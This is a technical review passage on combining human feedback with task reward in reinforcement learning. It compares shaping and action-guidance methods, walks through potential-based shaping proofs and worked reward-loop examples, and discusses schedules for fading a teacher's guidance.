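*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared all four methods, using Q-learning instead of Sarsa. The simulated teacher recommended one action, which received a positive value while all others received a negative one. In Pac-Man, when the teacher made a recommendation at every step and was right 55% of the time, action biasing and control sharing still beat the other two methods. In cart pole, when the teacher was right half the time, all four methods did badly, and control sharing never settled on a policy. Yu and colleagues concluded that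 methods that act on the choice of action do far worse than the others when feedback is error-prone.

These two results look contradictory because the games offer different numbers of actions. Pac-Man has four moves, so a recommendation that is right 55% of the time is much better than a random guess. A recommendation that is right 50% of the time in cart pole is no better than guessing, because there are only two moves. The ranking of the methods seems to reverse only when the feedback contains almost no information, in which case the designer should leave the feedback out.

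The same study also had ten volunteers act as the teacher, each for five runs per game. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing again beat reward shaping and Q augmentation. In cart pole, which the volunteers found harder to judge, all four methods did about equally well, and only slightly better than Q-learning alone. Yu and colleagues also built an agent that tried all four methods and gradually favoured whichever earned the most task reward. It did best in Pac-Man, where it chose action biasing most often during learning. In cart pole, it chose all four about equally often.

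### Predicted feedback as reward in a deep network

In all these comparisons, the learner represented its action values with a table or a weighted sum of features. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) successfully used reward shaping with a deep network that learned from images.

Their operator watched recordings of the agent playing the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, and marked actions and states as good or bad. The operator could also answer "not sure". A network with 20 output branches learned from these labels, ten branches for actions and ten for states. Each branch trained on a different random sample of the labels, so disagreement among them indicated that the network was guessing. The agent then learned from

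r = task reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus

The action bonus was 1 if the agent took the action the network rated best, and the state bonus was 1 if the network rated the next state as good. Either bonus became 0 if the branches' predictions differed too much. Xiao and colleagues kept the weights constant throughout training because they found no need to reduce them.

The agents averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with 70.5 for the same learning algorithm without a teacher and about 180 for Deep TAMER. In Skiing they scored −4,400, which matched a human expert and beat an agent that took whichever action the feedback network rated highest. The Skiing result is better evidence for combining the two signals, since Deep TAMER did almost as well in Bowling with predicted feedback alone. Agent57 has since passed the Bowling score without a teacher.

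Early in training, when the feedback network had seen few examples, the FRESH agent also sometimes got stuck in loops, staying where it could keep earning bonuses. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty whenever two successive images were nearly identical. This keeps the agent from standing still, but it wouldn't penalize a loop through visibly different positions, and a designer would have to find a suitable rule for each new game.

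The FRESH agent did almost as well when its network was trained on action labels alone as when it was trained on both action and state labels, but it never reached a high score with state labels alone. Knox and Stone's predictors had also been of little use for judging states, but their trainers had never been asked to judge states. The FRESH operator was asked to do so directly, so the earlier failure was probably not just a side effect of how people adapt to TAMER.

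FRESH shows that small, frequent bonuses can help a deep network when the designer filters out doubtful predictions and blocks the obvious loops. It does not contradict the 2012 ranking, because Xiao and colleagues did not test the same feedback network with action biasing or control sharing. Those methods might have done as well without the penalty.

### Has anyone rerun the comparison?

Recent researchers mostly treat the ranking as settled. Bahrpeyma says the central insight of these methods is that human feedback is not a task reward. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses human advice to steer exploration and does not change the reward. Neither tests the alternatives against each other.

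An influential survey, *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), concludes that methods acting on the policy perform better overall. It cites Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments, the Advise study and the first report on the virtual dogs. Because Knox and Stone's experiments are part of its evidence, the survey's agreement with them is not independent support.

The most useful recent evidence comes from Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on directional hints such as "more to the left" in *CueLearner*. They let the model adjust the agent's actions in every second episode, then switched it off after a set number of episodes. This is close to control sharing with β at 0.5, except that the model takes over for whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner was a deep network that received only the task reward.

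In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 hints cut the number of training steps by about a third. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, the agent learned to reach the goal with 350 to 500 hints, but never did without guidance. Schiavi and colleagues also trained a guide on plain right-or-wrong labels, which could match these results but needed five times as many labels in billiards and almost ten times as many in navigation. Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons, with five runs per condition.

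Guiding the choice of action therefore also works with deep networks, including when the guidance comes from signed feedback. Schiavi and colleagues did not include reward shaping, so their results do not show whether it would have done worse. None of these newer papers compares all four methods using the same deep learner, predictor and tasks. They also do not cover learners that adjust a policy without action values, and the original forms of Q augmentation and action biasing do not apply to such learners.

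The evidence is strongest for the setting Knox and Stone studied, which had a small task, a competent predictor, pessimistic starting values and a learner that updates action values step by step. In that setting, action biasing has beaten reward shaping with Sarsa, Q-learning and Bayesian Q-learning. Knox and Stone also cite a 2011 study by Sridharan in which action biasing sped up learning in keepaway, a simplified form of robot soccer. Control sharing's high rank is less certain because of the results in Pac-Man and Frogger.

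### Choosing among the four

Before choosing a method, the designer should check that Ĥ ranks actions better than chance, for example by running a TAMER agent for a few episodes and looking at its task reward. If Ĥ fails this check, none of the four methods is likely to help.

If the learner has action values, action biasing is the default. The designer should initialize those values near what a good policy earns, and set β so that the weighted differences in Ĥ are at first larger than the differences in Q. For action biasing in Mountain Car, Knox and colleagues used a scaling factor of 100, the largest that had worked in the 2010 setting. They chose it because a larger factor makes the agent respond more to its trainer.

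Control sharing is the better choice when the learner has no action values to add to, or when the designer trusts how Ĥ ranks actions but not the size of its predictions. The learner must be able to learn from actions it did not choose. The designer should keep β well below 1 unless the teacher is reliable, so that the agent regularly tries the actions it would choose itself.

Q augmentation suits a designer who wants to keep the guidance at a constant weight, provided the task is small enough for the agent to learn an accurate correction for every action. Switching the guidance off later can leave the agent with misleading values.

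Reward shaping is for software that accepts only a reward. The designer should keep the bonuses small compared with the task reward and, before training, add them up around any loops the agent is likely to follow. The designer should also keep watching the task reward after the teacher leaves, because in Mountain Car the collapse came as many as 50 episodes later.

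## How permanent guidance can change the best policy

Reward shaping can teach an agent the wrong policy even when the teacher never makes a mistake. If the bonuses for approved moves never end, the agent can get more reward by collecting them than by finishing the task.

### Three cells in a row

Three cells lie in a row, with the goal at the far end. The agent starts in the first cell and can step forward or back. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The teacher approves of every step forward and ignores every step back, so with a constant guidance weight, each step forward adds an extra reward of β.

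The direct route takes two steps and earns

β + 0.9 × (1 + β) = 0.9 + 1.9β

The agent could also step into the middle cell, step back and repeat this forever, which earns β on every other step:

β + 0.81β + 0.81²β + … = β / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26β

The loop earns more than the direct route once β exceeds about 0.268. At β = 0.2, the direct route earns 1.28 and the loop earns 1.05. At β = 0.3, the loop earns 1.58 and the direct route earns 1.47, so the best policy for the combined reward never reaches the goal. More training won't fix this, because the agent is correctly maximising the reward it receives.

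In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave extra reward for progress towards a goal to an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. The virtual-dog experiments suggest that ordinary teachers routinely create reward loops like this.

Suppose the teacher now also disapproves of each step back, with a penalty of β. Walking back and forth then earns β − 0.9β + 0.81β − …, which comes to β / 1.9, or about 0.53β. The direct route earns more at any positive β, so the agent no longer does better by looping.

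This fix works for the row, but it may fail elsewhere. For example, there might be a second route to the same goal that takes four steps, and the teacher might approve of every step because each one leads closer to the goal. The long route earns 0.729 + 3.44β, which is more than the short route earns once β exceeds about 0.11. The agent then takes the long route to collect more approval, and it never takes a backward step that the teacher could punish.

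Reducing β to zero removes both problems in any layout. Knox and Stone gave this reason in 2010 for wanting the influence of predicted feedback to fade over time or with repeated visits to a state. A designer who wants to keep the guidance needs bonuses that cannot add up to a net gain.

### Bonuses that cancel

Potential-based shaping has this property. Each state s has a score, or potential, Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

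F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding these bonuses to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions, including one about endings that later work added:

- The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent discounts future rewards.
- The scores stay the same throughout training and have a finite upper and lower limit.
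- The bonus uses the same γ as the agent.
- If episodes end, every final state has a score of zero.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path, discounting each one as the agent would:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Later scores cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero if the path ends in a final state, and shrinks towards zero if the path never ends. Every policy therefore collects the same total, −Φ(s₀), from a given starting state.

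In the row, let the scores be 0.2 for the first cell, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the goal. The bonus is then 0.25 for stepping into the middle cell, −0.32 for stepping back and −0.5 for entering the goal. The bonuses total 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.2 on the direct route and also −0.2 on the endless loop, so the direct route is still ahead by the full 0.9 from the task reward.

Individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus. If both ordinary cells have a score of −1, every step of the loop earns 0.1, for a total of 1. But the direct route earns the same total in two steps, because entering the goal earns a bonus of 1.

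Scores learned from data can easily break the condition on final states. If the first two scores are again 0.2 and 0.5 but the goal's learned score is −2, the direct route is worth −0.92 after shaping and the loop is still worth −0.2, so the agent avoids the goal. The designer has to set the final score to zero explicitly.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that if a designer knows nothing about how moves lead from state to state or what the task rewards, only potential-based bonuses are certain to be safe, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling the reward. Bahrpeyma points out that other bonuses are not always harmful. Equal rewards and penalties for stepping forward and back are not potential-based when γ is 0.9, but they are safe in the row and became unsafe only when the layout gained a longer route.

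### Scoring states when the teacher judges actions

The bonuses are safe because they change every action value in a state by the same amount:

shaped Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

*Reward Shaping* notes that the advantages stay the same. But a teacher's button press indicates that one action is better than another in the same state, and a score for the whole state cannot represent a lasting preference of that kind.

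Fixed potential-based bonuses can only give the agent a head start. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that, for Q-learning with a table, they have the same effect as starting every action value at the state's potential, Φ(s), and adding no bonuses. The two agents make identical choices if they choose by the differences between action values. The bonuses stay in the formula permanently, but they act as a starting guess that experience gradually replaces.

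Deriving the scores from the feedback predictor hardly helped Knox and Stone's agents in Mountain Car. If a teacher gives the right move a plus in every state, the highest predicted feedback is 1 in every state, so it doesn't show which states are closer to the goal.

Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method by giving a score to each pair of state and action. The bonus then depends on the next action, a′, as well:

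F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) gives an example of how this can still fail to convey the teacher's advice. An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and scores it 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and there is no discounting, the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement to take it.

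With discounting, the bonus can even have the wrong sign. Suppose each forward step in the row gets a score of 1 and each backward step gets 0. Two successive forward steps then earn bonuses of −0.1 and −1, although the teacher approved of both. In the middle cell, the agent learns a value of 0 for stepping forward and 0.81 for stepping back, so it would turn back if it used these values alone.

The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. The totals are then 1 for forward and 0.81 for back, the correct action values. Knox and Stone showed that this procedure is equivalent to Q augmentation when there are finitely many states and actions and only differences in value affect the choice. This equivalence explains why Q augmentation can keep β constant without changing the best policy, and why switching it off is risky.

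### Scores that change during training

A feedback predictor keeps changing while the teacher is active, whereas the original theorem assumes fixed scores. Some researchers had thought that an agent could not settle on a policy until its bonuses had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. The cancellation still works if the bonus uses each state's score at the time the agent arrives there:

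F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times when the agent arrives in s and s′. Suppose the middle cell's score is 0.5 when the agent enters, and the software raises it to 0.8 before the agent leaves. The step in added 0.9 × 0.5 to the discounted total, so the step out has to subtract the same amount. If the software used the new score instead, the step out would subtract 0.9 × 0.8, which is 0.27 more than the step in added. Such differences could favour one route over another.

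Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with random scores that never stopped changing, a harsher test than a predictor that gradually improves. They also showed that scores that change are no longer equivalent to a set of starting values, because starting values are set before the later changes are known. A designer can therefore keep influencing which actions the agent explores without changing which policy is best.

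The guarantee can fail for the many deep learners that store their moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that recalculating the arrival score of a stored move while keeping its old departure score breaks the cancellation. Updating both scores together keeps the bonus in the safe form, but each update then slightly changes the problem the learner is solving.

Another problem arises when the scores depend on the agent's current policy. Bahrpeyma argues that the proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state, and so does not show that the best policy in the original task stays the same. Feedback that varies with the agent's recent behaviour could easily produce such scores.

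None of this implies that the bonuses help, either. In theory, adding the same constant to every score should make no difference, but in experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025), which Bahrpeyma cites, it changed how well shaping worked in deep networks.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let an expert specify any reward for any action and have software find a suitable potential. Their method trains a second value function, Φ, alongside Q. It learns by the same kind of update, but from the negative of the expert's reward. Write H for that reward. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

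Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), on average

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a), so the potential-based bonus on the left equals exactly what the expert asked for. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can choose actions using its learned values alone, with no correction, and still find the best policy.

A test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with a program as the teacher, which rewarded every step right or down towards a goal in the bottom-right corner. When this reward was simply added to the task reward, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop. With the method, it learned much faster than an agent without advice.

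They also tried cart pole, where the program rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Their agent balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes and beat all the alternatives. Adding the reward directly did less harm here than on the grid, because the task is to keep going for as long as possible, so a loop is no disadvantage. It could still distort the task, since an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would earn no bonus.

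*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified a mistake in the argument for safety. The learned values at any moment differ from the true ones by the current Φ, so the starting value of Φ gives the correct difference only for the first move. Since the current Φ differs between actions, ignoring it can change which action looks best.

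The three cells show the consequence. Let the teacher's signal be 0.3 for each step forward, and suppose the agent has fallen into the loop and both value functions have become accurate for that behaviour. In the middle cell it has learned:

| | Forward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the bonuses | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Current Φ | −0.30 | −1.42 |
| Sum of the two | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that uses only the top row steps back and stays in the loop. The bottom row contains the true returns from the task reward, and an agent that used it would step forward. The method delivered the teacher's full signal, which was what made looping more rewarding than stepping forward. By this reasoning, the agent on the 20-by-20 grid should eventually have looped too. Perhaps 100 episodes were too few for Φ to become accurate.

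Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the earlier successes and pointed out that nobody had tried bad advice. They tried it on a two-by-two grid, using a program that rewarded moves away from the goal. Across 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the best policy, even with more random exploration at the start. When they added the current Φ back, the agent found the best policy.

The corrected version was no longer useful. When the program rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Good advice drives Φ below zero, and Φ keeps falling as learning continues. The earlier bonuses reflected a Φ of perhaps −0.1, but the correction uses the latest value, perhaps −0.3. The agent therefore subtracts more than it received, and the difference penalizes the recommended move.

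### Back to fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues then stopped altering the reward. In their new method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward alone. It learns the long-run sum of the teacher's rewards in a separate value function and adds this sum to Q when it chooses an action. The weight on the sum starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no direct effect, so the agent can converge to the best policy however bad the advice was.

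PIES found the best policy on the two-by-two grid with both good and bad advice. Good advice also sped up learning on the 20-by-20 grid and in cart pole. These results are weaker evidence that a designer can use the method without knowing how good the advice is, because the researchers tried several settings for each adviser on the small grid. They let the weight reach zero after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it can keep bad advice for too long and remove good advice too early.

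PIES resembles action biasing, except that it counts all future feedback instead of only the next signal. Behboudian and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the agent can consider where the advice leads. It also brings back the loop while the weight is high. If the teacher's signal is 1 for each step forward, an agent in the row that has learned accurate values will prefer the loop until the weight falls below 0.268. If the weight declines over 50 episodes, that happens in episode 38. Action biasing would never create this loop, because it adds the bonus for the next step only, and the next step forward reaches the goal.

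Researchers still study permanent bonuses. Bahrpeyma reviews several newer methods by Forbes and colleagues, designed mainly for bonuses that reward curiosity. One cancels every bonus with a later penalty before the episode ends. With γ at 0.9, for example, a penalty of 0.333 on the next step cancels a bonus of 0.3 now. Another uses the agent's value estimates to adjust any bonus that would make a worse action look best. In the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, this method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, which earlier corrections had lost. Its guarantee depends on the agent settling into a stable policy, and these tests did not involve a teacher's approval and disapproval.

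### Wrong values and wrong behaviour

Guidance that changes the reward does a different kind of damage from guidance that changes only the choice of action. Suppose the teacher now mistakenly approves of stepping back from the middle cell and ignores every other move, and let β be 0.3. By the task reward alone, stepping forward from the middle cell is worth 1. Stepping back is worth 0.81, because the agent can still reach the goal two steps later.

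With reward shaping, the loop earns 0.3 on every other step, or 1.58 in total. The agent learns that stepping back is worth 1.58 and acts on that value. It still holds this wrong value after the bonus ends.

Action biasing leaves the reward unchanged, and its effect depends on what the learner is estimating. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently. Its update uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so it learns the correct values, 1 and 0.81. But when the agent chooses an action, the bias adds 0.3 to the 0.81 for stepping back. The total, 1.11, is greater than 1, so the agent steps back every time.

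Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that its update uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the guided behaviour, including its detours. As the agent wastes time stepping back, the estimated value of doing so drops. When it reaches 0.7, the two choices tie at 1. With small learning steps, the estimate hovers around that point and the agent goes forward on a little over half of its visits to the middle cell. If β were greater than 1, the estimate could never fall far enough, and the agent would stay in the loop.

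| Method in the middle cell | Learned value of forward | Learned value of back | Behaviour while β is 0.3 | Behaviour just after β becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 1 | 1.58 | Always back | Still back |
| Action biasing with Q-learning | 1 | 0.81 | Always back | Forward |
| Action biasing with Sarsa | 1 | About 0.7 | Forward about half the time | Forward |

Under action biasing, a Q-learning agent's values can describe the best policy while the guidance continues, but its behaviour can't match those values until the guidance ends. A Sarsa agent's values can't describe the best policy until then either, although in this small case they already rank the moves correctly.

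Both kinds of learner must also try the moves the teacher discourages. The standard proof for Q-learning, as Devlin and Kudenko summarise it, requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. If guidance is so strong that the agent never steps forward from the middle cell, the value of that step stays at whatever the designer initially set. Keeping guidance out of the update therefore protects the values only if the agent still explores.

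### Which signal is the objective?

So far the best policy has meant the policy that earns the most task reward. Knox and Stone openly adopt this premise, writing that predicted feedback "provides guidance but not an objective". Behboudian and colleagues similarly call advice good if it is expected to speed up learning the task, for example because it rewards the best actions more often than others.

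But suppose the program on the two-by-two grid had steered the agent away from the goal because the goal cell was dangerous, and the task reward did not account for that danger. PIES would still have overcome the advice and reached the goal, but reaching it would have been a failure.

A simple oversight in the task reward can cause a less extreme case. One of the virtual dogs described earlier had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. Suppose a programmer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the yellow tile but forgets to penalise crossing green ones, and that the dog needs four steps to cut across them or six to go round. With γ at 0.9, the discounted return is 0.73 for cutting across and 0.59 for going round. Only the teacher's disapproval then keeps the dog off the green tiles, and it does so as long as its total, weighted by β and discounted to the start, is greater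 than 0.14. Once annealing shrinks β past that point, the trained dog starts to cut across, even though the teacher's judgements and the predictor's outputs have not changed.

Sometimes an agent has no task reward to learn from once the guidance is withdrawn. Knox and Stone thought this likely when an ordinary user trains a service robot. Cobot, the agent in LambdaMOO, had no purpose apart from pleasing the community's members. If the designer of such an agent reduces the guidance to zero, every policy earns the same return, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Bahrpeyma therefore treats a learned reward that replaces the task reward as a separate class. Such a reward can be said to preserve the best policy only if something else, such as people's judgement of the final behaviour, defines what is best.

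Permanent guidance can also make sense when the task reward is right but the agent is limited. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) starts from the finding that a designer can do better by giving a limited agent a goal that differs from the designer's own. In the row, an agent that looks only one step ahead sees no difference between going forward and going back from the first cell. A bonus for stepping forward solves this, but the problem returns as soon as the bonus is removed. Longer training doesn't help, because the agent is designed to look only one step ahead.

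Practical results give some support for keeping bonuses. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses without any guarantee about the best policy. The FRESH agent also did well with bonuses that never faded. These results are evidence that permanent bonuses need not ruin an agent. They are weak evidence that a teacher can make up for a faulty task reward, because engineers usually write a robot's bonuses themselves and adjust them until the robot behaves well, and Xiao and colleagues judged FRESH by the game's own score. A direct test would deliberately omit part of the task from the reward, have people teach that part, and compare agents that keep the guidance with agents that lose it.

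Keeping the signal also preserves the teacher's mistakes, and an agent that treats it as reward may again learn to repeat a loop of actions that earns approval. But if teachers use praise to communicate, as the experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest, a designer can keep respecting what a teacher wants without rewarding each approved step forever.

It therefore makes sense to separate two things that teachers express with the same keys. Approval of a step towards the goal is a hint about how to earn the task reward, and the agent no longer needs it after learning how. Disapproval of the green tiles expresses a requirement, since avoiding them is part of what the agent should achieve. If the designer can state the objection, it belongs in the task reward, where annealing won't reduce it. If not, the designer can train a separate predictor on objections alone and keep its weight constant.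 A signal that is never positive can't reward the agent for looping endlessly, but if the penalties on every route exceed the reward for finishing, the agent will do best by staying where it is.

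## Reducing the guidance as the agent improves

Knox and Stone reduced the guidance weight, β, by multiplying it by 0.98 after every episode. Other designers multiply it by 0.9999 after every step, which gives a very different schedule. Neither schedule depends on how well the agent is doing.

### How quickly the weight falls

If β starts at β₀ and the designer multiplies it by d each time, its value after n multiplications is

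β = β₀ × dⁿ

If the strength of the guidance is repeatedly multiplied by a decay factor d, it halves every ln 0.5 / ln d multiplications. That takes about 34 episodes with a factor of 0.98 per episode, or about 6,931 steps with a factor of 0.9999 per step.

The number of episodes those steps fill depends on how many moves the agent makes in each one. On the five-by-five grid, an agent that takes the shortest route makes eight moves per episode, so β halves in about 866 episodes. If the agent wandered for 1,000 moves per episode, β would halve in seven episodes. A per-step schedule therefore removes guidance fastest per episode when the agent is wandering and needs guidance most.

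In cart pole the effect is reversed, because a better agent keeps the pole up for longer. β halves after about 347 episodes if the agent drops the pole after 20 steps, but after only seven if it balances the pole for 1,000. A designer who chooses a per-step schedule should check whether episodes get longer or shorter as the agent improves.

### When guidance stops deciding an action

Under action biasing, the agent compares Q + βĤ for each action. Suppose Q is 1.5 higher for one action and Ĥ is 1.2 higher for the other. The guidance outweighs Q as long as 1.2β is greater than 1.5, or β is greater than 1.25. If β starts at 10 and falls by 2% per episode, it drops below 1.25 after 103 episodes. If it starts at 100, that takes 217 episodes.

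A designer can also choose the multiplier by deciding when the guidance should be outweighed. For that to happen after 50 episodes, with the guidance starting at 10, the multiplier has to be (1.25/10)^(1/50), or about 0.959.

The same β can determine one action and have no effect on another. On the grid, the better move in one square had an action value of 0.81 and the worse one about 0.66. If Ĥ is wrongly 1.2 higher for the worse move, the guidance outweighs the difference in action value until β falls below about 0.125, which takes 217 episodes if β starts at 10. Mistaken guidance therefore lasts longest where each mistake does the least harm, although small losses in many squares can add up.

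These calculations assume that the agent has already learned the difference in Q. While the guidance keeps the agent away from the better action, the agent tries that action only through random exploration, so it may learn the difference late. In that case, β can pass 1.25 without any change in behaviour.

Control sharing has no such threshold, because β is the probability that the predictor chooses the action. Under Knox and Stone's schedule, β started at 1 and fell to about 0.13 after 100 episodes. Even at that value, the predictor has a 68% chance of choosing at least one move in an eight-move episode.

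The starting weight for action biasing depends on the units of the task reward. In Mountain Car, each time step gives a reward of −1, so a weight of 100 lets a one-point lead in Ĥ outweigh a difference of up to 100 time steps, which is about the length of a good run. In a task with a total reward of 1 point, the same weight would take hundreds of episodes to decay enough that Ĥ no longer dominated the choice of action.

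### What a clock leaves out

If β shrinks by a fixed factor each episode, then after 103 episodes it has the same value for an agent that has mastered the task as for one that still fails every time. It also has the same value in every part of the task. Suppose β is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, and the agent first enters a new room in episode 150. By then β is about 5% of its starting value, so the agent makes little use of the teacher's judgement in a room where it has no experience of its own.

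COACH avoids this problem because its teacher can give less feedback as the agent improves. When a predictor supplies the guidance, the designer needs some other measure of when and where the agent still needs help.

### Following the teacher's attention

In 2012 Knox and Stone wanted a teacher to be able to step in at any point while an agent was learning from its task reward. If the teacher's influence is set by a single weight, β, that only falls over time, a teacher who arrives late has almost none. They replaced this schedule with an eligibility module, which raises β in situations where the teacher has recently trained the agent and lowers it when the teacher stops.

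The module describes each situation by a list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1. A feature is large when the agent is near one particular point in the state space. Each feature has a trace, e, also between 0 and 1. During training, the module raises the traces of the active features:

new eᵢ = min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 × fᵢ)

At every step without training, it multiplies all the traces by a decay factor below 1. The guidance weight is then the average trace, with the features that are most active now counting most:

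β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The constant c is the largest value β can take. Suppose c is 100 and there are three features, whose traces after some training are 1, 0.5 and 0. In a state close to the trained area, with features 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the average trace weighted by the features is 1.0/1.2, so β is about 83. In a state further away, with features 0, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.1, so β is 10. If the teacher then stops training until every trace has shrunk to a tenth of its value, β drops to about 8 in the first state and 1 in the second.

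For action biasing, the module keeps separate features for each action, so training one action mainly raises that action's weight. Control sharing needs one weight for the whole state, because the agent decides whether to consult the predictor before it picks an action.

Knox and Stone recognised that a teacher needs to see the agent respond quickly, but that an agent that responds fully abandons whatever it has learned from the task reward. As a compromise, the module raises β in steps. A fully active feature takes five steps of training to reach its maximum.

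The module still measures only where the teacher has been training the agent. If the teacher leaves an area too soon, the traces there fade as fast as they would if the agent had mastered it. Unlike with a global clock, the teacher can correct this by going back and training the agent there again.

### Training an agent that is already learning

Knox and Stone tested the module in Mountain Car and cart pole, with both action biasing and control sharing. For action biasing, they set c to 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole. For control sharing, they set it to 2 in Mountain Car and 1 in cart pole. When c is 2, the predictor has full control wherever the average trace is at least one half.

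One author acted as the trainer and used a button to start and stop training. In Mountain Car, the trainer taught some agents for the first 16 episodes and others for 12 episodes after they had learned alone for 20. In cart pole, the trainer taught some agents for the first 12 episodes and others for 8 episodes after they had learned alone for 25. The agents learned from the task reward throughout, for 500 episodes in Mountain Car and 150 in cart pole.

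In every condition, agents earned a higher average reward than Sarsa alone. The advantage was smallest, relative to the variation between runs, for control sharing in cart pole with late training, but those agents still earned almost twice as much as Sarsa. Training from the start gave the highest average over a whole run, as expected, because more of the run came after the teaching.

Knox and Stone then asked whether learning alone first had been useful, or whether a late teacher might as well restart the agent. They compared the two groups over equal numbers of episodes, counting from when training began. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they had received fewer episodes of training. The teacher's intervention had apparently not erased what they had learned alone.

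Knox and Stone call this last result conclusive, which is too strong. Each run needed its own training session, which took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole, so each condition had only three runs. They acknowledge that this is too few to show statistical significance. The trainer also knew exactly how the module worked. And because the module was compared with Sarsa alone, the result does not show that it did better than a plain falling weight would have.

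### Agreement between the teacher and the task reward

Another possibility is to set the weight by how often the teacher's advice matches what has worked. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, had an agent keep several of its best policies learned from the task reward, and one separate policy learned from human feedback. The weight on the feedback is

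weight = sum of (performance × agreement) / sum of performance

A policy's performance might be the number of lines it clears in Tetris, and its agreement is the share of choices on which it matches the feedback policy. Suppose one policy clears 100 lines and has 80% agreement, while another clears 50 lines and has 50% agreement. The weight is (100 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5)/(100 + 50), or 0.7.

Four people with little knowledge of the tasks gave the feedback, on average twice per game of Tetris. Over 5,000 games, agents that used this weight cleared significantly more lines than agents without a teacher. They also beat agents whose weight on the feedback fell after every game, but this may be weak evidence about well-timed withdrawal. A weight multiplied by 0.98 after each game would be below 0.01% of its starting value after 500 games, so the feedback would have had almost no effect for most of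 the experiment.

In Sridharan's robot soccer experiment, about one signal in ten was deliberately wrong, and the agents still kept the ball longer than agents trained with Sarsa alone.

This rule measures reliability and does not withdraw guidance. As the agent improves, it agrees more with a good teacher, so the weight on the guidance rises. The higher weight does little harm, because guidance that recommends what the agent would do anyway changes nothing. The risk is greater early in training, because a poor agent disagrees with a good teacher and the rule then reduces the teacher's influence just when it would help most.

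A designer can judge when to withdraw the guidance by counting how often it changes the agent's choice, meaning how often the action with the highest Q + βĤ differs from the action with the highest Q. If they differ in 30% of decisions, a cut in β could change a lot of behaviour at once, whereas at 1% the designer can remove the guidance with little immediate effect.

### Performance and uncertainty

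The most direct measure of the agent's improvement is its score without guidance. A designer could pause training every 20 episodes, run five episodes with β at zero, and lower β only if the agent scores nearly as well as it does with guidance. The guided score alone would be misleading, because guidance from a good predictor can produce a high score even if the agent has learned nothing.

Such tests take time away from practice, and five episodes may give noisy results. Bahrpeyma raises a similar concern about methods that adjust a bonus based on the difference between training runs, since deep reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between random seeds.

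Recent methods automate this kind of adjustment. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which a second program adjusts the weights of several extra rewards as the agent's abilities change. It did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. Designers defined the rewards, so the results do not show how the method would handle a person's changing standards.

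Other methods reduce the guidance as the agent's uncertainty falls. In a 2018 method by Marom and Rosman, a designer's prior belief about the rewards loses influence as the agent collects evidence. In a simple version, a prior that counts as much as ten observations would make up half of the estimate for a state after ten visits and a tenth after ninety. Unlike a single schedule for all states, this withdraws guidance only where the agent has gained experience. A strong but mistaken prior can still take a long time to fade.

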